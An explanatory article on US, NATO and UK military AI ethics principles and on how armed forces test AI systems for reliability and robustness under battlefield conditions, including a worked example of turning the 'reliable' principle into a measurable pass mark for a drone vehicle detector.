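# Military AI principles and robustness testing under battlefield conditions

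## Why militaries test AI differently from other equipment

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgment, such as finding vehicles in aerial video, steering a drone or ranking possible targets. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense (DoD) adopted five ethical principles requiring such software to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. (The DoD has used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Armed forces try to find out whether a system is reliable, and whether its operators can control it, through test and evaluation (T&E). They measure how well the system works, first in its developers' hands and then in the hands of the people who will fight with it.

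The US Air Force has run such tests on aircraft and missiles for more than seventy years. Much of that experience carries over to AI, but some does not, because of how developers build most current AI, and war makes the problem worse.

### The main kinds of military AI

American researchers have tested computer vision, software that interprets images, in earnest since the early 1980s. Its main military use is target recognition. In April 2017 DoD set up Project Maven to apply commercial image-recognition software to drone video. The software detects objects, classifies them and follows them from frame to frame, which speeds up work that analysts had done by eye. Much of the public record of how Maven tested its models comes from the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the Air Force requested.

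Autonomous vehicles and drones carry out a task, such as flying a route, without a person steering them. In the Air Force's Skyborg project, engineers developed software for drones that fly alongside piloted aircraft. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes cheap semi-autonomous drones as already reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from AI, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Autonomy means handing a task to a machine, and AI is one way for the machine to do it. A drone that flies from one programmed waypoint to the next has some autonomy but may contain no AI.

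Decision-support software advises people and leaves the action to them. Such systems analyse intelligence, recommend targets and present commanders with ranked courses of action (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*). The Air & Space Forces Association's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes an Air Force experiment in which programmers used AI to "match effectors", which means pairing a target with the weapon or other means best suited to deal with it. A person still decides, but may have to do so very quickly. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

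Large language models are trained on enormous quantities of text and answer written requests with text. US Central Command used one of them, Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) describes a newer tool that relies on software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and is meant to give commanders new options almost at once. Language models are hard to test because people use them for jobs that nobody trained them to do. Testers have to find out which jobs a given model does reliably, and how reliably it does them.

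### How a trained model works, and how it fails

Suppose developers want software that finds tanks in aerial photographs. A conventional programmer would write rules. In machine learning, the technique behind nearly all the systems above, developers instead collect thousands of photographs, and people label each one "tank" or "no tank". The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them.

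The formula turns the brightness and colour of each photograph's pixels into a score for "tank", say between 0 and 1. At first, the parameters produce useless scores. A training program compares each score with the photograph's label and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, going through the whole collection many times. When the errors stop shrinking, the developers freeze the parameters and check the model on labelled photographs that they had held back. In service, the model scores each new image, and if the score passes a threshold, the operator sees a box around the object.

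This procedure does not ensure that the parameters capture what a person would recognise as a tank. If every tank in the collection stood on sand in bright sun, the score may depend partly on sand and sun. The formula will also produce a score for any image, including a snowfield at dusk, and a high score does not mean that the training photographs covered such a case. Models of this kind cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside their training data. The National Academies committee gave the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in the cold. It also noted that dirt building up on a sensor can slowly degrade results, and that even an update to the sensor's software can change the data enough to affect them. A little extra noise, invisible to the human eye, can also change the answer, and the model gives no warning in any of these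 cases.

Radios and engines fail more predictably than AI systems. An engineer can trace a radio's range to its transmitter power, antenna and terrain, and can usually name the part of an engine that will wear out first. Testers call the range of conditions in which a machine works properly, such as altitude, speed and weather, its performance envelope. Inside the envelope, behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and testers know beforehand where to look for exceptions. Physics predicts that an aircraft will handle differently near the speed of sound, Mach 1, and research on human users has established that two-way voice links become much harder to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, no theory predicts where "the analogs of Mach 1 and 200 milliseconds will be" for most machine learning. The conditions in which a system performs badly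 may be scattered through the middle of the envelope instead of lying at its edge.

Equipment testing has long relied on measuring performance under a few conditions and estimating the rest. A test pilot flies at a handful of speeds and altitudes, and engineers fill in the values between them. With a learned model, good results at two points are weak evidence about the point halfway between. Tests are also hard to repeat, since a difference in the input too small for testers to control may change the output.

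All this applies only to learned models. Older "procedural" AI, in which programmers write the logic in readable code, can be tested like ordinary software. Readable code has not made weapons safe, however. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) acknowledges that earlier automated weapon systems produced "tragic accidents". It argues that engineers could work out afterwards why those systems had acted as they did, whereas modern models are "trained, not programmed" and behave unpredictably outside their training conditions. ARI was pressing for policy attention, but DoD's own testers agree with it on the technical point.

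### What a battlefield adds

A camera above a factory conveyor belt records much the same scene every day, so the images an AI system processes there stay close to the ones it was trained on. Specialists call a difference between the two a distribution shift, and such shifts are common on a battlefield.

Many of the battlefield conditions that can degrade an AI system come from weather and terrain. Rain and fog distort what a sensor records, snow covers the outlines that a model relies on, and smoke and dust hide part or all of the target. Lenses also get dirty or crack, sensors fail, and data arrive with gaps. An opponent may also jam radio signals by drowning them in noise. A jammed drone may lose its link to the operator, and if the jamming covers satellite navigation, it may also lose track of its position. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels advises US forces to presume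 that most future operations will take place where connections are poor or nonexistent.

Bad connections also make it harder to correct for distribution shift. Commercial developers usually do this by collecting fresh data from machines in service, retraining the model and sending out an update. Many of their tools assume a constant, fast connection to a data centre. The National Academies committee judged that this assumption fails in most Air Force operating environments, especially during a crisis or conflict, and that units at the front would probably need the means to retrain and retest models themselves.

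The remaining source of stress is the enemy. Besides using traditional camouflage and concealment, an opponent can alter a scene so that a learned model misclassifies it, without touching the computer. An opponent may also tamper with the training data months earlier. Opponents also learn from what works and adapt. In the briefing *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, Elliott (2022), then DoD's chief of AI testing, gave this adaptation as one reason to keep monitoring systems after they enter service.

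Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when its inputs or surroundings differ from those in training. Natural robustness concerns changes that nobody intended, such as fog, blur, a new camera or a lost signal, while adversarial robustness concerns changes that an opponent has chosen in order to cause an error. Smoke can be either kind of change, since it may drift from a burning building or come from a grenade thrown to hide a vehicle. A weakness that bad weather exposes once in ten thousand images may be tolerable, but an opponent who discovers it can exploit it every time.

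The meaning of "robustness" varies in the technical literature. Some engineers mean that small changes in the input make little difference to the output, while others mean that even the worst result is acceptable. DoD's testers have sometimes used the word only for natural changes and "resilience" for hostile ones. Jane Pinelis, then responsible for AI assurance at DoD, made this distinction at a 2022 workshop, as recorded in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023).

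### Who does the testing

The Air Force has traditionally divided test and evaluation into two types. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing the system. It covers components, software and their integration, and determines whether the product meets its technical specification and the contract. In operational testing, representative users try to accomplish the mission with the complete system, in conditions as close as possible to combat. For aircraft, these are separate phases. A system that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes goes to the units. Either phase may use a red team, a group that plays the opponent and tries to make the system fail so that developers can fix the weakness before a real opponent finds it.

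A few institutions recur in this work:

- The **Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E)** sets DoD policy for operational testing, oversees the tests of major programmes and gives independent assessments to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.
- The **Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO)** exists to speed up DoD's adoption of data and AI, and it also writes testing guidance and supplies shared test software.
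- The **Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)** pays for research well ahead of any purchase. In its 2020 AlphaDogfight contest an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, in simulation.
- The **Government Accountability Office (GAO)** audits federal programmes for Congress.

According to a GAO count that the National Academies committee reproduced, as of April 2021 the Army had 232 unclassified AI projects, the Navy had 215, and the Air Force and Space Force together had 80. Only six of those 80 had procurement money; the rest were research and development. The test community was therefore mostly discussing systems that it had not yet had to pass or fail.

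### What the testers said was new

A National Academies committee wrote that the systems-engineering principles behind earlier weapons apply equally to AI and are the right starting point, but it also listed eleven major differences. Several concern data. A model depends on the examples used to train it, so corrupt or incomplete data amount to a defect in the product, and a model that works in one region or season may need adapting for another. Developers also update AI frequently, and each update needs some testing, while fielded systems need instruments that record how performance changes. Developmental testing, operational testing and release to units are therefore no longer clearly separate stages. The list also includes attacks on the model itself and the difficulty of explaining or auditing its outputs.

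The list's claims that fielded systems change continually as they learn and that their behaviour is "non-deterministic" both need qualifying. In its chapter on requirements, the National Academies committee explained that most current models do not learn by themselves in the field, and that most are deterministic, in that the formula combines its inputs in a fixed way. The randomness comes from the data, through noisy sensors and shifting conditions, which affect every sensing system. A narrower and better-founded distinction is that theory gives a poor account of how many AI models respond to such noise, and that these models often fail abruptly and in ways people do not expect.

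Testers admitted that they were unprepared. "We are not classically trained to do this," one speaker told the committee. A participant in the 2022 workshop said that standard measures of a classifier's accuracy were new to many people in Air Force testing. A DOT&E official said that the office's established test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no equally proven replacements. The official also asked how much testing is enough, a question the committee could not answer in general either. Elliott had pointed out the year before that testers can cover only a fraction of the conditions in which an AI system will operate, and that generalising from that fraction is hard. In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and that DOT&E had not yet published formal guidance for the department.

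Maven had already shown that independent testing could catch problems in a vendor's update. In 2019–20 a commercial vendor updated a computer-vision model that was already in service. Every earlier update had improved on the one before, but this one scored worse, and further runs with additional test data did not help. Although users needed the update immediately, the team trusted the test over the model and held the update back. It later learned that the vendor had lost several key data scientists within a few months, and that their replacements, who knew the model less well, had not tested the update enough. Maven could check the vendor's work because it kept its own test data, which vendors never saw. The National Academies account gives no scores and has an insider's slant, since the committee included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had built on Maven's lessons as first director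 of DoD's Joint AI Center. The case is still useful because the drop in test results was the only sign of a problem caused by staff turnover at a supplier.

DoD published its guidebook on developmental testing in February 2025. It mainly covers the kind of machine learning Maven used and leaves much of the material on language models to later editions, on the grounds that the discipline of testing them is "still in its infancy".

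## What the ethical principles say

In July 2018 DoD's leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles for AI. The department had a practical reason to want them, because Google had pulled out of Project Maven that year after its employees protested. Jack Shanahan, who ran DoD's Joint AI Center when the principles came out, said they were helping to regain the technology industry's support, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*.

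The Defense Innovation Board spent fifteen months developing its principles. According to the Department of Defense (2019), the process included more than 100 interviews, public hearings and two practical exercises. The board's *AI Principles*, a long paper explaining the draft, lists the experts who attended the closed sessions, including Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Lucy Suchman, a scholar of AI in warfare who later criticised the result. More than twenty generals, admirals and senior civilians also examined the draft for problems it might cause in operations.

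The Defense Innovation Board unanimously approved the principles at a public meeting at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. According to the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), the debate before the vote "swirled around the 'off switch question'" of how to stop a deployed system that misbehaves. DoD adopted an edited version on 24 February 2020 for both combat and non-combat uses. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and added six tenets for carrying them out, but DoD reversed parts of its responsible AI policy in 2026.

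### How DoD changed the draft

Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* reported that Shanahan attributed most of the edits to lawyers and said the final language kept "the spirit and intent" of the draft. The board had described goals that DoD "should" set itself, and DoD made all five principles firmer by writing that it "will" do these things. The table summarizes the other differences, using the final wording from the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020).

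| Principle | Board's draft, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | DoD personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
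| Traceable | Technical experts have an appropriate understanding of the systems, with auditable methods, data and documents | Relevant personnel have that understanding, with the same auditable material |
| Reliable | A well-defined domain of use, with safety, security and robustness tested inside it | Well-defined uses, with safety, security and effectiveness tested within them |
| Governable | Ability to avoid unintended harm or disruption, and human or automated shutdown of systems showing unintended escalatory or other behaviour | Ability to avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems showing unintended behaviour |

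### What each principle requires

The responsible principle holds people accountable for what AI systems do, because the board regarded the systems as tools with no legal or moral agency. It described three layers of responsibility. The people who design, buy and test a system answer for that work, and commanders and operators answer for their decisions during the fighting. Afterwards, military justice deals with individuals, while the United States answers to other states for wrongful acts. The board added that commanders can be responsible only if they have training and accurate information about how the system behaves.

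DoD would show that it has met this principle mostly through records, such as the name of the official who approved each step, proof of training, and investigations that ended with someone held accountable. Testing the machine alone cannot provide this evidence. But a test with operators can show that the duty is impossible to carry out, for instance if they have two seconds to check a target and need twenty.

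Two edits narrowed the principle. Under the board's draft, human beings remain responsible for a system's outcomes, even if everyone builds and uses it with care and it still strikes the wrong building. The adopted text makes DoD personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using the system, and does not mention outcomes. (The responsibility of the state under international law is unaffected.) Changing "human beings" to "DoD personnel" also excludes, on an ordinary reading, engineers at private suppliers. The board had worried that suppliers might take more risks because the US government protects some of them against claims by injured third parties.

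The equitable principle concerns bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some people than on others. The board avoided the word "fair" because DoD wants an unfair advantage in combat. It expected the principle to matter more in office work than in combat. For example, promotion software trained on past promotions may repeat old prejudices. The board also cited a 2016 ruling against Idaho, whose automated formula for allocating disability benefits relied on flawed data and produced disproportionate results for different populations. In combat, the board wanted some bias, towards hitting enemy fighters and away from harming civilians.

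Testers can measure part of this by comparing error rates between groups. They might find, for example, that a model mistakes civilians for fighters more often in one region than in another. This comparison can't show whether DoD took "deliberate steps", which would have to be checked in its records, or how small the difference must be. Replacing "avoid" with "minimize" made the lack of a threshold a bigger problem, because a team that knows about a remaining bias can now say it reduced the bias as far as was practical, and the principle contains no figure to contradict that. The edit also made the principle broader, since the board's draft covered only bias that would harm people and the adopted text covers any unintended bias.

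Much of the evidence for the traceable principle is documentation. The board recommended datasheets, which record how developers collected and labelled their data and its intended use. It also wanted logs of who used a system and for what purpose. For systems that keep learning in service, it suggested automatically running hypothetical cases and saving the outputs as a history of the systems' behaviour. Small devices at the front may lack the storage for detailed records, and the board thought this trade-off needed research.

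An auditor can check whether such documents exist and are complete. It is harder to establish whether personnel have an "appropriate understanding", although testers could ask operators to predict where a system will fail and compare the predictions with the results. Shanahan cited this principle as one where DoD had gone further than the board, because "relevant personnel" is a wider group than "technical experts". The term can include commanders and operators as well as engineers, and it leaves DoD to decide who is relevant.

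The "reliable" principle is the most direct instruction to testers. DoD must state what a system is for and test its safety, security and effectiveness for that purpose throughout its life. Evidence of compliance would be a written statement of the use, results from tests that match it, and new results after each significant update. The principle sets no pass mark, so a system that did badly in its tests has still been "subject to testing". The board saw this gap and separately recommended that DoD develop benchmarks for AI performance, including comparisons with people.

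The final text of this principle replaced the draft's "robustness" with "effectiveness". The lawyers may have chosen "effectiveness" only because it is the customary word in weapons testing, but the two words mean different things. A model that finds nearly every tank in clear weather is effective in clear weather, but that result gives little idea of how it will do in smoke. Under the adopted text, testers have to test the model in smoke only if DoD has made smoky conditions part of the declared use.

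The governable principle requires engineers to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to provide a way of stopping systems that behave in unintended ways. Testers can check this too, by introducing a fault, feeding in data from unfamiliar conditions or cutting the radio link, and then timing how long the system takes to detect the problem and stop. They need a definition of unintended behaviour before they start.

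The draft that reached the board's October 2019 meeting required an ability to "disengage or deactivate" misbehaving systems. Some board members argued that this left too much to chance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, and the board added the words "human or automated". DoD later removed those words, restoring almost exactly the wording that the members had objected to.

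Air Force Times suggested that this edit could be contentious. Its practical effect is smaller than it looks, because "human or automated" would have allowed a builder to fit only an automatic cut-off, so neither version guaranteed that a person could turn the system off. The board gave its reason in a footnote, saying that DoD may already use weapons that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department.

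DoD also deleted "escalatory". The board had in mind opposing automated systems that react to each other faster than people can step in, a danger it compared to a stock-market crash driven by trading programs. It suggested a military equivalent of the "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices reach a set threshold, such as limits on the amount of force a system may use. Escalation still falls under "unintended behavior" in the adopted text, but testers no longer have a specific prompt to look for it.

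### "Appropriate levels" and "well-defined uses"

The phrase "appropriate levels" comes from Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomy in weapons. At talks in Geneva in 2016, American diplomats conceded that some people might find it "overly vague" but argued that no single standard suits every weapon. They said the right level of human judgment depends on what the weapon does, how the operator interacts with it, how near civilians are, how quickly the situation may change, what the risks are and what the mission is.

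This is reasonable, since a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles over open water leaves no time for deliberation, while a drone above a town usually allows a second look. But the American list only gives factors to consider, without weighting them. Two officers can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts and both call their answer appropriate, and no test result could prove either of them wrong. Testing is possible only after someone turns the phrase into a requirement for a particular system, for example that the operator must see a current image and have at least ten seconds before approving a strike.

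The phrase "explicit, well-defined uses" creates a different problem, because it defines reliability only for the uses DoD declares. Suppose DoD declares that a model will find vehicles in daytime video from one type of drone over desert, and the model does well in tests under those conditions. A unit then flies the same drone over snowy forest. The test results are still valid for desert, but they provide very little evidence of how the system will perform over forest, where it is untested. The unit may not even have broken the principle, which requires DoD's systems to have defined uses but does not expressly forbid anyone to go beyond them.

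The board's "domain of use" would have been somewhat stricter, since a domain naturally includes conditions as well as a purpose. "Finding vehicles in drone video" is an explicit use, but it doesn't specify weather, terrain or jamming. If a programme office declares only that use, its testers have a weak basis for insisting on tests in fog.

The office also has a reason to declare too narrow a domain, since the tests are then cheaper and easier to pass, but soldiers will be tempted to use the system outside it. A broad domain would require more tests than anybody can run. The board admitted that defining the domain can be "incredibly difficult" for some learning systems, and that adequate testing of many AI systems working together might be impossible. It wanted systems used for risky tasks to detect when they had left their domain and then to stop or ask a person for guidance. Current models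 cannot do this reliably, so keeping a system within its domain still depends on the people who write the declaration and those who decide whether to follow it.

### NATO, the United Kingdom and the Political Declaration

NATO adopted six principles in October 2021 as part of its first AI strategy. Five correspond closely to the American ones. Under the sixth, lawfulness, which NATO listed first, members will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law. NATO kept the word "robustness" in its reliability principle and added a reference to certification procedures. When the allies revised the strategy in July 2024, they left the principles unchanged and called for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI.

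Britain's Ministry of Defence published five principles in June 2022, in a policy paper called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Two of them are firmer than their American counterparts. One requires accountability for the "outcomes" of AI systems, a word that DoD's lawyers removed from the American text. The other requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", so those who want to field a system must show that it meets this standard. In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, an internal rulebook on dependable AI, which directs defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff as an instruction from their employer, but outsiders cannot enforce it as law.

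The United States tried to spread its own wording further through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that it launched in February 2023 for other states to endorse. Forty-nine countries had joined by December 2023, according to Javadi's *European Democratic Multilateralism in Shaping Global Military AI Governance* (2024). The declaration repeats the American formula of well-defined uses and testing for safety, security and effectiveness. Under the declaration, states should also make sure that systems that continue to learn do not lose critical safety features. The final version of November 2023 dropped the first version's commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*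 (2026).

### Where the REAIM summits stand

In 2023, the Netherlands started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which brings together governments, companies and researchers. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a non-binding document. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, reports that more than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague in 2023. It reports that more than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China.

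The third summit, at A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, went less well. Eighty-five states attended, but Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that only 35 had endorsed its "Pathways to Action" by the close. RSIS put the total at 40 later that month. Neither the United States nor China had endorsed it. The document supports systematic testing throughout a system's life but leaves out three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission, including a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Kenya has since offered to host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

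Relations with Washington explain part of the decline. Horowitz and Kahn argue that countries hesitate to sign statements of principle when they are unsure where they stand with the great powers. RSIS rejects another explanation, that a rival process at the United Nations drew support away, and points out that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both processes. At the UN, the United States and Russia voted against the resolution that set up informal talks on military AI, and China voted for it. Russia still attended the talks in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not, having argued that UN decisions on the future of AI would violate national sovereignty. Just Security reported that most of the states attending wanted a permanent UN process. In November 2026, governments at a separate UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, according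 to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

### Are the principles too vague to forbid anything?

Suchman, who had taken part in the board's consultations, told reporters in 2020 that she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", meaning ethical language adopted for appearances. "The word 'appropriate' is open to a lot of interpretations," she said. It is hard to identify an act that would break a rule worded this way, because a commander who lets a system pick targets almost unsupervised can claim that almost no supervision was appropriate. The board also wrote that some principles may override others depending on the context, which gives the commander a second defence.

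On this view, the law of war is what mainly constrains military AI. This body of treaties and custom requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. The board did not dispute that this law comes first, and built its principles on it. It quoted DoD's manual, which places the legal duties on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon itself. Anyone using an autonomous weapon must refrain from using it if they expect excessive harm to civilians, and may have to take precautions such as monitoring it or having it deactivate itself after a set time.

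Applying the law, however, depends on testing. A commander can form a sound expectation of civilian harm only by knowing roughly how often the system makes mistakes in the conditions at hand. Someone must have measured that error rate beforehand, as the "reliable" principle calls for.

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch consider existing law insufficient and want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand and predict, and those designed to attack people. It would allow others only with limits on their targets, area and time of operation, and situations of use. Großwald's *Britain Gains Access to Ukraine's Battlefield-AI Corpus* (2026) noted a further call by the UN and the ICRC for binding rules in 2026. A prohibition on unpredictable weapons would settle what the American principles leave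 open, but states would still have to test a weapon to find out whether it was prohibited.

Shanahan replied to the critics that the principles were deliberately broad, so as not to constrain soldiers with restrictions that might soon be out of date. A better defence is that the principles have to cover a wide range of uses. The board expected most military AI to have nothing to do with lethal force and to be used in maintenance, supply, medical care and similar work. A fixed requirement for human approval strict enough for a missile would be absurd for software that orders spare parts. Horowitz and Kahn have a related worry that negotiations over binding rules will lose touch with the systems armed forces are already fielding, when militaries want help in using AI safely.

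The principles have to be general because they cover both warehouses and weapons, but DoD's directive for weapons alone is no more precise and relies on the same word, "appropriate". The board had recommended sorting DoD's uses of AI by risk and giving the dangerous ones more scrutiny, which would have allowed stricter wording where it mattered most. The board's footnote on shutdown also shows that a wish to keep options open for weapons shaped the language, along with the needs of logistics. The charge of vagueness is therefore largely right about the responsible principle. It is weaker against the reliable principle, because DoD would violate that principle on any reading if it fielded a system with no declared use, or with no tests for that use.

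## How principles become requirements

Before engineers can build a "reliable" system, someone has to specify what that system must do, in which conditions and how often it may fail, in terms a tester can check. DoD has tried to organise this work through a memo, a strategy, a toolkit for project teams and, for weapons, a directive.

Kathleen Hicks's memo of May 2021 dealt mostly with organisation. According to the Department of Defense (2021), DoD would carry out its ethical principles under six tenets:

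1. Responsible AI governance: offices at every level oversee the work and answer for it.
2. Warfighter trust: users get training, and testing draws on live monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and users' feedback.
3. AI product and acquisition lifecycle: teams manage risk with common tools and policies throughout a purchase.
4. Requirements validation: responsible AI goes into the requirements for AI systems, including those that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, approved for several services at once.
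5. Responsible AI ecosystem: DoD works with universities, companies and allies.
6. AI workforce: DoD recruits, trains and keeps people who can do all this.

The fourth tenet matters most to engineers. A requirement is a written statement of what a product must do. Suppliers design the product to meet it, and testers check whether it does, so a principle left out of the requirements is easy to drop when time or money runs short.

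The memo gave a working council 150 days, until October 2021, to turn the tenets into a plan. Hicks didn't sign the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway until June 2022. It set out 64 "lines of effort", which were tasks for DoD's offices, not specifications for any one system. In January 2023, nearly three years after adopting the principles, DoD was still instructing officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for them.

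### The toolkit and its questions

CDAO, DoD's AI office, calls its Responsible AI Toolkit the cornerstone of the Pathway. The toolkit is a website of questions, worksheets and more than 70 software tools, most of them open-source, for teams building or buying AI. According to CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, the office drew on earlier worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DoD, and on a civilian risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CDAO described the first version as a "minimum viable product". A separate toolkit covers generative AI.

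The toolkit centres on an assessment called SHIELD, named after its six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect via continuous monitoring. Operationalizing an idea means turning it into something a team can measure. CDAO spreads these activities over seven stages of a system's life, from first proposal to retirement, and a team may repeat an activity at several stages.

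"Statements of Concern" link the stages. Each describes in a sentence or two something that could go wrong. The team adds an estimate of how likely and serious it is, a remedy, and a way to measure whether the remedy works. One of CDAO's *Examples of Statements of Concern* is that users will reuse and adapt the system. The suggested remedy is to appoint people to monitor how units use it and to assess each adaptation for risk. This would help with the model tested over desert and then flown over snowy forest, if the person monitoring hears about the flight in time and has the authority to stop it.

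Robustness has its own questions in the testing stage. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* asks teams whether they have tested the system and its components against four groups of problems:

- Perturbations, natural and adversarial. These are changes to the input, such as haze on a lens or a pattern that an opponent has painted on a vehicle's roof.
- Adversarial attack, meaning deliberate attempts to make the system fail. This overlaps with the first group, and CDAO does not draw the line between them.
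- Drift and data poisoning. Data drift is distribution shift over time, for instance when winter comes. In concept drift the right answer changes, as when an enemy starts carrying rocket launchers in civilian lorries. Poisoning is tampering with the training data.
- Human error and unintended or malicious use. An operator may set the alarm threshold too high, or use a detector meant for surveillance to aim a weapon.

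CDAO also asks about tests of components, both alone and together. A camera, a model and a radio may each pass separately but fail when connected, for example because the radio compresses the video until small vehicles blur into the background. For swarms, teams should test the devices working together. Where it makes sense, CDAO suggests red teams, bounties for finding flaws, and "fuzzing", which feeds software many malformed inputs to see what breaks.

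A team that has run the test can answer yes to most of these questions whatever the result, which is the same gap as in the "reliable" principle. CDAO addresses this at an earlier stage by asking whether every requirement has "benchmarks of success and failure". The toolkit does not supply these benchmarks, so the team has to choose its own numbers.

### From "reliable" to a pass mark

Imagine that the Army wants software to find vehicles in video from a small, unarmed drone. An analyst will check every detection before warning a patrol on the ground. The "reliable" principle calls for an explicit, well-defined use and for testing within it, so the team first specifies in writing that the software will be used on daylight video from this type of drone, flying between 300 and 1,000 metres above farmland, in clear air or in fog with at least one kilometre of visibility.

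CDAO then has the team translate requirements in steps. An operational requirement, in the soldiers' terms, might be that the patrol learns of vehicles ahead before coming within their range. The resulting functional requirement is that the software must mark vehicles in the video and alert the analyst within two seconds. Technical requirements specify the accuracy and speed the model must reach on the drone's own processor.

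Measuring the detector's accuracy requires both recall, the share of real vehicles it finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real vehicles. Lowering the threshold for an alert usually raises recall and reduces precision. CDAO asks which kind of error would do more harm. Because an analyst checks each alert, a missed vehicle is worse than a false alarm, unless there are more false alarms than the analyst can handle. If the same model aimed a weapon, the team might well decide that false alarms are worse.

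The team also writes a Statement of Concern: "Fog will hide vehicles' outlines, and the detector will miss them without warning." It plans to collect training video in fog and to warn the analyst when visibility drops. It can now make a claim that somebody could prove wrong:

*Within the declared use, the detector finds at least 90% of vehicles in clear air and at least 90% in fog, and at least 80% of its alerts are correct in each condition.*

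For the test, the Army films 400 vehicles from above in clear air and 400 in fog, and withholds the video from the developers. Suppose the detector finds 392 vehicles in clear air (98%) and 340 in fog (85%). The detector fails, whatever its precision. If the claim had been that the detector finds 90% of vehicles "in clear air or fog", the team could have pooled the results, reported 732 out of 800 (91.5%), and passed. Neither the principle nor the toolkit rules out the looser wording.

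The team can now retrain the model on more video shot in fog and repeat the test with fresh video, or remove fog from the declared use. Either option satisfies the principle, though the second leaves the patrol without help on foggy mornings. CDAO's later stages include an operational test on the hardware soldiers will use, since a model that keeps up with the video on a laboratory computer may lag on a drone. CDAO also wants teams to check whether users' training worked, log failures and investigate their causes.

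The imagined team chose the 90% figure, and a real team would also have to choose its own. It could base the figure on what the patrol needs, on how well an analyst does unaided, or on what the current model already achieves. The last is the easiest threshold to meet, but it gives the patrol the least information.

### Which documents bind

CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* is meant to give users "a wide array of considerations", and a team can skip any of them, including the question about perturbations, without disobeying an order. Hicks's memo ordered the offices it named to appoint representatives and meet deadlines, but it set no performance threshold for a programme, so for engineers it was guidance.

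A contract clause differs in that it binds the supplier. If the claim above is in the contract, the Army has grounds to refuse a detector that finds only 85% of vehicles in fog. The two sides will probably argue about what was meant if the contract requires only "responsible AI". CDAO planned to add standard contract language to the toolkit, but the first version did not include it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicted that the aims of a new presidential memorandum on military AI would reach companies through contract clauses.

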